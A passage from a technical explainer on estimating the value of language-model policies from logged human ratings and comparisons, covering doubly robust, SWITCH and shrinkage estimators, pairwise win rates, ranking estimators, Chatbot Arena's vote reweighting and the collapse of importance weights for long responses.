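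In a large log, the model reduces the last variance term from 1.01 to 0.02 but leaves the 0.65 from users' judgements unchanged. With 1,000 records, the standard error falls from 0.041 to 0.026, the same as with SNIPS. The model has little advantage over SNIPS here because there is only one kind of request and the three approval rates are similar, so subtracting one average from every rating works nearly as well as subtracting a prediction.

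Reward models are more useful when approval rates vary between prompts. Suppose half the requests are easy, with a 90% approval rate for every reply, and half are hard, with a 10% rate. The difference between easy and hard requests adds to the variance of SNIPS, which is about $0.75/n$. A doubly robust estimator whose reward model separates the two types has a variance of about $0.43/n$, so it needs 43% fewer ratings for the same precision.

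### Fitting and correcting on different records

All of this assumes that the model is independent of the records used to correct it. A flexible model fitted to the same records could memorise their ratings. It would then have no errors on those records, so the correction would be zero and the doubly robust estimate would equal the direct method's, even if the model predicted other ratings badly.

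The usual solution is sample splitting. Wang and colleagues divide the log at random into two halves, fit the model on one and compute the doubly robust estimate on the other. They then swap the halves and average the two estimates, so every rating contributes to a correction. Responses to the same prompt should go in the same half, because otherwise the model can learn from one half how people react to a prompt in the other.

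The target policy must also be independent of the records used to evaluate it. Jiang and Li add that the policy and the reward model need not be independent of each other, so a developer can train both on the same part of the data. For RLHF, this means setting aside some human judgements before any training begins. The reward model's errors will look too small if they are measured on judgements used to train it.

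### Using the model where weights are large

Keeping the estimate unbiased makes it noisier, because most of the noise then comes from the few records with very large weights. In the refund example, the direct method has a fixed error of −0.04, but its typical error is smaller than the doubly robust estimator's until the log reaches about 420 records. Combining the two would be useful.

The worst-case result for IPS led Wang and colleagues to do this. When expected rewards can be anything up to a limit $R_{\max}$, it puts the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator at no less than

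$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2\sigma^2] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2R_{\max}^2]}{700\,n}$$

The second term comes from having no knowledge of the rewards. In the proof, a separate random draw sets the reward for each combination of context and action, so the reward for one combination gives no information about the reward for another. In this worst case, the doubly robust estimator improves on IPS by at most a constant factor. A larger improvement is possible only if the rewards follow a pattern and the reward model captures it.

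Their estimator, SWITCH, uses the model only where the weights exceed a threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat V_{\text{SWITCH}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\, w_i r_i\,\mathbf{1}(w_i \le \tau) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)\,\mathbf{1}\big(w(x_i,a) > \tau\big)\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A variant, SWITCH-DR, uses the doubly robust estimator instead of IPS for the small weights. A threshold of zero gives the direct method, and a very high one gives IPS for SWITCH and the doubly robust estimator for SWITCH-DR.

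A gentler approach is to shrink the large weights in the doubly robust correction. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, derive two ways to do this by minimising upper bounds on the error. One bound assumes nothing about the quality of the model and leads to ordinary clipping. The other takes the model's quality into account and gives what they call optimistic shrinkage:

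$$\hat w = \frac{\lambda}{w^2 + \lambda}\,w$$

With $\lambda = 25$, a weight of 5 becomes 2.5 and a weight of 50 becomes 0.5. Beyond a certain point, the new weight falls as the original weight grows, whereas clipping keeps it at the cap.

The table applies these methods to the refund replies, treating the model's predictions as fixed.

| Method | Estimate from the ten records | Average over many logs | Standard error with 1,000 records |
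|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Doubly robust | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.026 |
| Self-normalised doubly robust | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.026 |
| SWITCH-DR, threshold 3 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.011 |
| Doubly robust, weights clipped at 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.018 |
| Doubly robust, optimistic shrinkage, $\lambda = 25$ | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.016 |

Clipping does much less harm when the estimator includes a reward model. It causes a bias of −0.02, compared with −0.14 for IPS, because it now discards part of the model's error instead of part of the reward. The policy that always shows c also now ranks correctly above the one that always shows a, with average estimates of 0.63 and 0.40.

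The direct method and SWITCH-DR come closest to 0.58 on the ten records, but only because the reward model happens to be accurate. If it had predicted 0.2 for c, both would have given about 0.35. The developer has to choose SWITCH-DR's threshold without knowing how accurate the model is.

Wang and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises the estimated variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. The bound assumes that the model could be completely wrong wherever the estimator relies on it. On the ten records, the estimated variance is 0.076 if c keeps its weight and 0.012 if the model replaces it. But the target policy shows c half the time, so relying on the model could introduce a bias as large as 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. The rule therefore keeps the weight, and the estimate stays at 0.95. This caution limits the damage from a bad model but also gives up some of the benefit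 of a good one.

### Tests on labelled data

Testing these estimators requires knowing a policy's true value, which a real log doesn't contain. In 2011, Dudík and colleagues avoided this problem by using nine public classification datasets, in which each example has features and a correct label, such as the measurements of a handwritten digit and the digit itself. They treated the possible labels as actions and a classifier as the target policy, with a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. To imitate a log, they picked a label uniformly at random for each example and revealed only whether it was correct. Because they knew all the correct labels, they could compute the classifier's true error rate.

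They trained the classifier and a linear model of the loss on half the data and computed the estimates on the other half, repeating the random choice of labels 500 times. The table shows the root mean squared error in the estimated error rate.

| Dataset | Examples | Labels | IPS | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 214 | 6 | 0.194 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| Ecoli | 336 | 8 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.101 |
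| Vehicle | 846 | 4 | 0.062 | 0.281 | 0.058 |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 10 | 0.099 | 0.193 | 0.076 |
| Page-blocks | 5,473 | 5 | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| Optdigits | 5,620 | 10 | 0.023 | 0.175 | 0.023 |
| Satimage | 6,435 | 6 | 0.021 | 0.174 | 0.019 |
| Pendigits | 10,992 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.208 | 0.016 |
| Letter | 20,000 | 26 | 0.049 | 0.213 | 0.030 |

The doubly robust estimator beat the direct method on every dataset. It beat IPS on seven datasets, tied on one and was slightly worse on another. Its largest gains over IPS, of 23% to 39%, came on Letter, where having 26 labels means weights of 26, and on the three smallest datasets other than Vehicle. Elsewhere the gains were 10% or less. The direct method beat IPS only on the two smallest datasets, where IPS was very noisy. The direct method's error was all bias because the experiment used the same model and examples in every repetition. The comparison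 left out SNIPS, which might have achieved part of the improvement over IPS without a model.

A second test used data on how often each of about 3.9 million browser cookies was recorded visiting an internet portal. Dudík and colleagues sampled cookies with unequal probabilities and used the sample to estimate the true average of 23.8 visits. Adding a linear model to IPS reduced the error by 13.6% on average.

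In their 2014 paper, Dudík and colleagues used a log from a search engine that had randomised whether a web link, a news item or film information appeared first. They fitted a linear reward model to one million records and computed estimates on ten sets of 20,000 records. As a check, they estimated the value of the logging policy, which they knew. The direct method overestimated it by 21%, with a standard deviation of 1% across the ten sets. The IPS estimate was 0.5% too low and the doubly robust estimate 2.6% too low, each with a standard deviation of about 4%. Dudík and colleagues suspect that slightly inaccurate propensities caused the doubly robust estimator's error.

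Either the linear model was inadequate or the later records differed from the earlier ones. A shift in actions can't explain the 21% overestimate, because the policy was the same. The direct method gave the most stable estimates, so anyone judging by stability would have trusted it most. A reward model can likewise give nearly identical average scores on every batch of prompts and still be wrong.

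Wang and colleagues also used ten classification datasets but made the problem harder. Their logging policy followed the probabilities of a classifier trained on a skewed sample, so some weights were very large. They repeated the experiments with noisy rewards, replacing half of the rewards with coin tosses. Under these conditions the direct method sometimes beat the doubly robust estimator by a wide margin, which never happened with uniform logging.

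SWITCH-DR performed best overall, and its advantage was larger when rewards were noisy. On some datasets, the direct method did well with little data, but IPS and the doubly robust estimator overtook it as the log grew. SWITCH-DR beat both the direct method and IPS on these datasets. Where the direct method did poorly at every log size, SWITCH-DR did about as well as IPS and the doubly robust estimator. Another method for combining the estimators used a less cautious estimate of the bias and tended to fall back on the direct method whenever the alternatives were noisy.

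Su and colleagues compared shrinkage methods in 108 conditions, which combined nine datasets, six logging policies and two kinds of reward. They first used the true values to choose the amount of shrinkage. With a fitted reward model, clipping was significantly better in between 49 and 58 conditions, and optimistic shrinkage in between 28 and 30. Without a model, optimistic shrinkage was better in 51 conditions and clipping in 21. This is odd, because optimistic shrinkage was designed to benefit from a good model, and it suggests trying both methods.

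The best way to fit the reward model also depended on the estimator. Weighting the fit by the squared importance weights worked best with shrinkage, but no single weighting was clearly best for the direct method. So the weighted fit that fixed the news page example is not a general solution.

Su and colleagues tested rules for choosing the amount of shrinkage from the data alone. A cautious rule that added a margin to the estimated bias did best with noiseless rewards but much worse with noisy ones. A rule without the margin did well with both, so it is the safer choice for human ratings, which are noisy.

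### When the correction disappears

These tests involve at most 26 actions. The doubly robust estimator has a further problem with long text. Xiang and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation with 1,000 labelled records, a faulty reward model and very little overlap. Almost all the importance weights were close to zero, so the correction was negligible and the estimator did poorly.

The same thing happens when small differences between language models accumulate. In the earlier example, where token probabilities shift slightly at every step, the median weight of a 500-token response is about 0.00001. In most logs, the doubly robust estimate is then little more than the reward model's average score, but occasionally a single record with an enormous weight makes it very inaccurate. When the average weight is well below 1, the human ratings barely correct the reward model.

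## Estimating from pairwise comparisons and rankings

A rating gives each logged response its own reward, but a comparison gives a single judgment on two responses, so estimating a win rate requires changes to the IPS and doubly robust formulas. The change is small when the opponent is the logging policy, but using any other policy as the opponent can make the estimate much noisier.

### One comparison, two uses

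Xu and colleagues work out the easier case. The logging policy $\pi_0$ writes two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to each prompt independently, and a person picks one. Let $z = 1$ if the person prefers $y_1$ and $z = 0$ otherwise. The quantity to estimate is $W$, the win rate of the target policy $\pi$ against $\pi_0$. Because $y_2$ is already a draw from the opponent, only $y_1$ needs a weight. With $w(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$,

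$$\mathbb{E}[w(y_1)\,z] = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{y_1, y_2} \pi_0(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}\,P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = W$$

The two roles are interchangeable. Treating $y_2$ as the target policy's response and $y_1$ as the opponent's gives $\mathbb{E}[w(y_2)(1-z)] = W$. The average of the two is the IPS estimate:

$$\hat W_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,w(y_{i1})\,z_i + w(y_{i2})\,(1-z_i)\,\big]$$

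Each comparison therefore contributes half the weight of the winning response. Using each comparison twice removes noise, though it doesn't double the data. If the target policy is identical to the logging policy, every weight is 1 and each comparison contributes exactly one half, the true win rate, whichever response won. In this case, an estimate that used only $w(y_1)\,z$ would have a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons.

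The estimate can still exceed 1 when a few weights are large. Self-normalising fixes this, as it does for ratings, by dividing the estimate by the average of $\frac{1}{2}(w(y_1) + w(y_2))$, which should be 1. The result is the winners' share of the total weight, which always lies between 0 and 1.

The doubly robust version adds a preference model $\hat g(y, y')$, which predicts the chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. It can come from a Bradley-Terry reward model or from something more general. Each comparison contributes

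$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat g(y, y_1) + \hat g(y, y_2)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w(y_1) - w(y_2)\big)\big(z - \hat g(y_1, y_2)\big)$$

To compute the direct part, the developer samples new responses from the target policy and predicts how they would do against both logged responses. The rest corrects that prediction with the person's choice. Take one comparison in which the weights are 2 and 0.5, the model gives the first response a 0.6 chance of winning, and the direct part is 0.55. If the first response wins, the contribution is

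$$0.55 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0.5)(1 - 0.6) = 0.85$$

and if it loses,

$$0.55 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0.5)(0 - 0.6) = 0.10$$

IPS would give 1.00 and 0.25. If the prediction of 0.6 is right, the two doubly robust outcomes average 0.55, so the correction averages zero. The correction depends on the difference between the weights. If both responses had a weight of 2, the person's choice between them would have no effect, because the target policy favours both equally.

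This formula requires the predictions for the two orders of a pair to add up to one, so that $\hat g(y, y') + \hat g(y', y) = 1$. A Bradley-Terry model always satisfies this, but a judge that favours whichever response comes first does not. Suppose the judge overstates the first response's chances by 0.1 in either order, which makes the direct part 0.1 too high. The correction for $y_1$ lowers the estimate and the correction for $y_2$ raises it by the same amount on average, so the estimate stays 0.1 too high however many people are asked. Averaging the judge's predictions over both orders solves the problem.

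### A different opponent

If the opponent is a policy $\mu$ that wrote neither response, both responses need weights:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)}\,\frac{\mu(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,z + \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\frac{\mu(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)}\,(1 - z)\right]$$

Every probability here is conditional on the prompt. Multiplying weights shrinks the effective sample size further. In the refund example, the target policy's weights alone cut the effective size of a large log to 33% of its actual size. If the opponent differs from the logging policy as much as the target policy does, the products of weights cut it to about 11%.

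One way to compare two policies is to estimate each one's win rate against the logging policy, which takes only one weight per response. But the policy with the higher win rate may still lose to the other in a direct comparison.

Many preference datasets also mix responses from several models, so each weight must use the propensity under the model that wrote the response. If the two responses in every pair come from different models, and only one of those models is the opponent of interest, the estimator can use each comparison only once.

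### How well the doubly robust win rate works

Let $g$ be the true preference probability and $\varrho$ the ratio of a response's true propensity to its recorded one. If the preference model passes the swapping test, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat W_{\text{DR}}] - W = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_0}\big[(1 - \varrho(y))\,(\hat g(y, y') - g(y, y'))\big]$$

This is the same product of errors as for ratings. Only one propensity appears, because the opponent's response comes straight from the log.

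Xu and colleagues also prove that the estimator's mean squared error equals the efficiency bound, plus two terms that shrink faster than the bound as both models improve, plus the square of a product of the two models' errors. The efficiency bound is the smallest error that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples without further assumptions about the data. For the estimator to reach it, the product of the two models' errors must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. If each error shrinks like $n^{-0.3}$ with a constant of 1, then with 10,000 comparisons each is about 0.063 and their product is about 0.004, well below the sampling error of about 0.01. An estimate that relied on the preference model alone would have an error of about 0.063 from that model.

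The theorem assumes that every importance weight is at most some constant, but the bound in the main text omits that constant. The omission is harmless with a handful of prepared replies, but with long text the constant can be so large that the guarantee has no practical value.

They tested the estimator on film reviews from IMDb, an online film database. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on 25,000 reviews and had it complete reviews from their first five words. In place of human raters, they used a sentiment classifier. The reward was the classifier's log-odds that a review was positive, and they used the Bradley-Terry model to simulate choices from these rewards. They then trained a target policy on those choices. Because the classifier could score any number of responses, they could compute the true win rate, 0.681, from 25,000 new prompts.

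The researchers tested the estimator with correct and incorrect versions of the preference model and the logging policy, averaging over 500 simulations. The incorrect preference model returned a random number between 0 and 1, and the incorrect logging policy was the language model before fine-tuning. With both incorrect, the error was large and barely fell beyond 800 comparisons. Correcting either one reduced the error greatly, and with both correct it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons.

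They repeated the test with a model of 7 billion parameters. The table gives the root mean squared error, calculated from their published figures.

| Comparisons | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Only the logging policy right | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Only the preference model right | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

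When only the logging policy is right, the error levels off at 0.129, although in theory it should go to zero. This is probably because of clipping. Xu and colleagues capped the weights at 100 when the logging policy was right and at 40 when it was wrong, and the resulting bias doesn't shrink as the log grows. If the larger model's true win rate was also near 0.68, guessing 50% without looking at any choices would have given an error of 0.18, so exact propensities corrected only part of the useless preference model's error.

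The correct preference model was the function that generated the choices, so the direct method alone would have been nearly exact. Adding a correction with wrong weights increased the error to 0.259 at 500 comparisons. The test confirms the algebra, but no developer has a perfect model of people, so it doesn't show how the estimator performs with a preference model fitted to real human choices.

### Averaging a learned reward

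A developer can also avoid importance weights by fitting a reward model to the comparisons and averaging its scores over the target policy's responses. *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) analyses how accurate this method is and how many comparisons it needs.

The setting is more general than a bandit because a task has $H$ steps and each action affects what comes next. One dataset records these transitions and another records people's choices. The method fits a neural network to the choices to estimate a reward for each step. It then uses fitted Q-evaluation, which works backwards from the last step to estimate the total reward still to come under the target policy.

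With a single step there is nothing to work backwards through, and the central idea reduces to one inequality. Let $\eta$ be the distribution of the responses that people compared, and let $w = \pi/\eta$. Then

$$|\hat V - V| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\eta}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big]}$$

The last factor is the reward model's typical error on the kind of response people judged. The factor before it measures how far the target policy moves away from those responses, and in a large log it is roughly $\sqrt{n/\text{ESS}}$. This factor is about 1.7 for the refund policy. If the effective sample size is 1% of the log, the factor is 10, so a reward model that is typically off by 0.05 could misjudge the policy by as much as 0.5.

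Li, Ji and colleagues replace that factor with a smaller one that measures only the differences between policies that a smooth function could detect. This matters for text because two models may almost never write the same sentence and yet write sentences that people value about equally. IPS treats such models as having no overlap, while a reward model trained on one model's sentences can help estimate the value of the other's. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the reward is smooth.

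The number of comparisons needed depends on that smoothness, $\alpha$, and on how many underlying features drive people's preferences, $d$. Ignoring logarithms, the reward model's error shrinks like

$$n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha + 2d)}$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and one feature, this rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes 8 times as many comparisons. With four features, it is $n^{-1/6}$, and halving the error takes 64 times as many. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes 4 times as many samples. In longer tasks, the target policy's mismatch with the preference data is added to its mismatch with the transition data, so a poor match in one does not multiply the effect of a poor match in the other.

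Li, Ji and colleagues conclude that evaluation from preferences can be as efficient as evaluation from observed rewards, provided that preferences are smooth and depend on few features. They add that this explains why small preference datasets are enough to fine-tune large models, but that claim goes further than their theorem. The theorem gives an upper bound with unstated constants, so a developer can't use it to work out how many comparisons to buy, and it doesn't show that real preferences have the required structure.

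One assumption is that raters always have the same third option for every prompt, with a reward of zero. Comparisons alone determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and this option fixes that constant. A "both are bad" button could serve as the third option if people applied the same standard to every prompt, but someone asking about medicine may well be stricter than someone asking for a limerick.

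### Rankings and the top choice

Bhargava and colleagues start from ranked lists. For each prompt, the logging policy lists $K$ of $L$ possible responses and a person reorders them. As explained earlier, they define a policy's value as the chance that its first response is also the person's favourite. IPS carries over directly, with a whole list $A$ as the action. The weight $w_i$ is the target policy's probability of producing the logged list $A_i$, divided by the logging policy's:

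$$\hat G_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\;\mathbf{1}(\text{the first response in } A_i \text{ is the favourite})$$

Treating each ordered list as a single action wastes data. Seven responses can appear in 5,040 orders, so each list has a tiny propensity. The estimator also gives zero weight to a record if the logging policy put the favourite response second and the policy being evaluated would put it first, even though the record shows exactly how the evaluated policy would have done.

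Their improvement rests on the assumption that a person's favourite depends on which responses are in the list and not on their order. The order can then drop out of the weights. Let $S$ be the set of responses in the list, and let $\nu(S)$ and $\nu_0(S)$ be the probabilities that the target and logging policies produce that set in any order. If $a^\star$ is the favourite, the set estimator is

$$\hat G_{\text{set}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\nu(S_i \mid x_i)}{\nu_0(S_i \mid x_i)}\;\pi(a_i^\star \mid S_i, x_i)$$

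where the last factor should be the chance that the target policy would have put the favourite first, given that it listed these responses. If people rank all seven responses, only one set is possible. Every weight is then 1 and no importance weighting remains. A doubly robust version adds a reward model.

The proof that this estimator is unbiased has a gap. Bhargava and colleagues assume that a policy builds its list by drawing responses one at a time without replacement. Suppose the policy gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and lists two of them. It produces the list 1, 2 with probability $0.5 \times 0.3/0.5 = 0.300$ and the list 2, 1 with probability $0.3 \times 0.5/0.7 = 0.214$. When it lists these two, response 1 therefore comes first with probability $0.300/0.514 = 0.583$. But the paper's formula divides the response's probability by the total probability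 of the responses in the set, which gives $0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625$. The formula is also wrong for the other two possible sets.

| Responses listed | Probability of the set | Lower number first, by the sampling rule | Lower number first, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.514 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.325 | 0.615 | 0.714 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.161 | 0.533 | 0.600 |

If people always prefer the lower number, the policy's true value is 0.586, but the set estimator averages 0.650. This error occurs even when the target policy is the logging policy, and more data doesn't remove it. The faulty step in the proof uses only the fact that the favourite depends on the set, but it also requires the formula to match the sampling rule, as it does when people rank every response. For shorter lists, a simple but tedious fix is to add up the probabilities of all the lists that begin with the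 favourite and divide by the probability of the set. The set version of the doubly robust estimator needs the same fix.

Bhargava and colleagues ran synthetic tests with seven possible responses and, by default, lists of two and 3,000 records. They evaluated five target policies in each of 50 runs. When the reward model had the right form, the set version of the doubly robust estimator had the smallest error, followed by the ordinary doubly robust estimator. IPS over lists was worst when people ranked all seven responses, but the set estimator did well in that case. Adding noise to the reward model's inputs made the direct method less accurate than the IPS estimators but affected the doubly robust estimators less.

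They also counted how often each method put two policies in the wrong order. The direct method was among the best when its model was correct, and the set doubly robust estimator was always among the best. Both ranked policies more accurately than the latent rewards that RLHF optimises, which is unsurprising because latent rewards measure a different quantity.

The most realistic test used 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses from well-known language models. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, was the logging policy. The target policies were mixtures of Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3, ranging from all Phi-3 to all Llama 3. For lists longer than two, the set estimator had the smallest error, followed by the two doubly robust estimators, whose errors were almost identical. IPS over lists had the largest error at every list length.

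For lists of two, the direct method worked well because the chance that the first response was preferred was close to one half on most prompts. A model that always predicted 0.5 was therefore nearly right, and the weights only added noise. But a measure that stays near one half for every policy gives little help in choosing between them. The researchers used each language model's probabilities to rank seven existing responses that neither model had written, and ignored everything else the models might have written. The preference rankings in Nectar came from AI rather than people, because its makers built it for training on AI feedback.

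The chosen definition of value adds to the difficulty because it can fall when a policy's responses improve. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that lists a response with reward 5 followed by one with reward 4 scores 73%. The score drops to 50% if the second response's reward improves to 5, and rises to 99% if it worsens to 0.

### Reweighting model pairs in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, avoids the problem of tiny propensities by treating the model, rather than the text it generates, as the action. A visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The number of possible pairs is limited and the site chooses which pair to show, so the propensity of each pair is known. However, the votes can be used to evaluate only models that took part.

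The site favours pairs of models for which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval most, a rule described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). If two pairs have the same estimated variance, one with 100 votes is about 30 times as likely to be chosen as one with 1,000. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, random sampling needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the models' scores.

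To undo the uneven sampling, Chiang and colleagues divide by the probability $P_t(a)$ of showing pair $a$ at time $t$. With $H_t = 1$ if the second model wins, the estimated win rate for the pair is plain IPS:

$$\hat\theta(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \frac{\mathbf{1}(A_t = a)\,H_t}{P_t(a)}$$

The leaderboard scores come from a Bradley-Terry fit that weights each vote's loss by $1/P(A_t)$, so the fit behaves as if every pair had been compared equally often. The standard errors remain valid when the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately true.

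If that model were exactly true, the weights would not affect the scores in a very large log. When it fails, they determine which average the leaderboard reports. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 75% of the time. These rates do not form a cycle, but no single score per model reproduces all three. If all pairs meet equally often, the fit puts B about 12 points above A, on a scale where 400 points mean odds of ten to one. If A and B meet eight times as often as the other pairs, it puts A about 27 points above B. Weighting the pairs equally puts B ahead again. This weighting is a choice about what to estimate, and someone who cares most about the direct contest between A and B could reasonably choose differently.

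*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that one score per model fails to describe real votes between similar models, which are the pairs an adaptive rule tends to favour. Statistical models that allow cycles predict new votes hardly any better, so cycles don't seem to be the main cause. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses inverse-probability weights on Arena data for the same purpose, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

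The site's sampling has become more even over time. Under an earlier version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (LMArena is a former name of the site), a public model's chance of appearing rose with its score and the uncertainty in that score. By April 2026, sampling was typically uniform, with more battles for new and leading models, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Under the current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, uniform sampling remains the norm, with adjustments allowed for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience.

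In July 2025, LMArena also began to weight battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This protects new and retired models, which have fewer votes, but it widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties, as unequal weights would. LMArena has published the code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank.

Reweighting needs overlap, meaning that every pair of models must have some chance of being compared. Every battle includes at least one public model, so two unreleased models are never compared. A retired model is also never compared with one that arrived after it left. Weights can't supply these missing votes, so the scores depend on the Bradley-Terry model to fill them in from shared opponents. The claim in all three versions of the policy, that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site sets the sampling probabilities,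 is therefore too strong.

Weighting the pairs also cannot correct errors in the votes. Chiang and colleagues had experts re-judge 160 battles for each of two pairs of models. In one pair, visitors had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b in 81% of battles, while the two experts preferred it in 87% and 89%. They attribute the disagreement mostly to visitors overlooking factual errors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also documents how companies test several variants privately and publish only the best one, whose score is likely to be inflated by luck. Arena still allows such tests, but it marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release.

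Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and since May it has counted these votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that they favoured the model on the left, and also models from the same company as the one the visitor had been talking to. To correct for this, Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit. The correction works if the bias shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every model, which is doubtful for visitors' loyalty to a company. The new battles also involve longer and harder prompts and more programming. A model with most of its votes from before the change has therefore faced an easier mix of prompts than a newer one, and weighting by pair doesn't correct for that difference.

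## Long responses and conversations

Arena can weight its votes because it chooses among a limited number of model pairs. Weighting is much harder when the action is the text itself, because a response's importance weight is a product with one factor per token. Small differences between two models multiply until a few records carry nearly all the weight.

### How fast the weights collapse

For a response $y$ of $L$ tokens, the logarithm of the weight is a sum:

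$$\log w(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose each term varies independently with a variance of 0.01, which means that the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. The sum then has a variance of $0.01L$. If it is roughly normal, its mean must be $-0.005L$, because the average weight is 1. The average squared weight is then $e^{0.01L}$, so the effective sample size as a share of the log is about

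$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{n} \approx \frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-0.01L}$$

| Tokens | Effective share of the log | Median weight | Share of records that carry half the expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 0.78 | 24% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.08 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.007 | 0.08% |
| 2,000 | 0.0000002% | 0.00005 | 0.0004% |

For 10,000 ratings of 1,000-token responses, the formula gives an effective sample size (ESS) below 1, although the ESS calculated from an actual log is always at least 1.

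The approximation assumes that tokens are independent, that the sum of their log ratios is normally distributed, and that the logged dataset is large enough to include the rare, very large weights. Real tokens are not independent, and if their log ratios are positively correlated within a response, the total weight concentrates on a few responses faster. Many tokens are nearly certain under both models and add almost nothing to the sum, while the choice between opening with "Yes" and "No" may add a lot.

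A model sampled at temperature 1 without truncation gives every possible text some probability, so overlap holds formally and IPS is unbiased, but this helps little in practice. About 96% of logs with 10,000 ratings of 2,000-token responses would contain none of the records that account for half the expected weight. If ratings are unrelated to the weights, the IPS estimates from those logs average about half the true value, and a very small number of logs with extremely large estimates make up the difference. *The Replay Gap* (2026) therefore treats the near-zero probability of most target text as a failure of overlap.

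A developer can also score new responses with a calibrated judge, without using weights. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes this approach from two others. The methods below try to make better use of the old ratings.

### Weighting features instead of actions

Recommendation systems have a milder version of this problem, with thousands or millions of products to choose from. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, propose weighting each record by a feature of the action, such as a film's genre. If $p(e \mid x, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ has feature $e$, the weight is

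$$w(x,e) = \frac{p(e \mid x, \pi)}{p(e \mid x, \pi_0)}, \qquad p(e \mid x, \pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,p(e \mid x, a)$$

When the usual action weights exist, a feature's weight equals the average weight of the logged actions that share it, so extreme values tend to average out. Features can also make up for actions that the logging policy never takes. In one of their examples, the target policy takes such an action 20% of the time, which biases IPS. But both policies produce all three features, and the largest feature weight is 1.5, compared with 4 for the actions.

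The estimator is unbiased if the logging policy sometimes produces every feature that the target policy produces, and if the action affects the reward only through its features. Suppose a chatbot can apologize with a refund offer, which 80% of users like, or without one, which 40% like. The logging policy uses both replies equally often, and the target policy always offers the refund. If the only recorded feature is "apologetic", every weight is 1 and the estimate averages 60%, although the true value is 80%.

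In simulations with 10,000 records, the mean squared error of IPS was 1.38 times that of the feature-based estimator when there were 10 actions and 12.38 times when there were 5,000. With 1,000 actions, the ratio fell from 9.10 at 800 records to 4.87 at 25,600, because IPS benefited more from the extra data. The simulations were designed to satisfy the second assumption.

Saito and Joachims then hid some of the 20 features from the estimator. Its error was lowest with four hidden, because the reduction in variance outweighed the added bias. The same trade-off appeared in a test on 100,000 records from an online fashion shop with 240 items. Using all the features gave results similar to IPS, but selecting features automatically beat IPS in about 80% of resampled logs.

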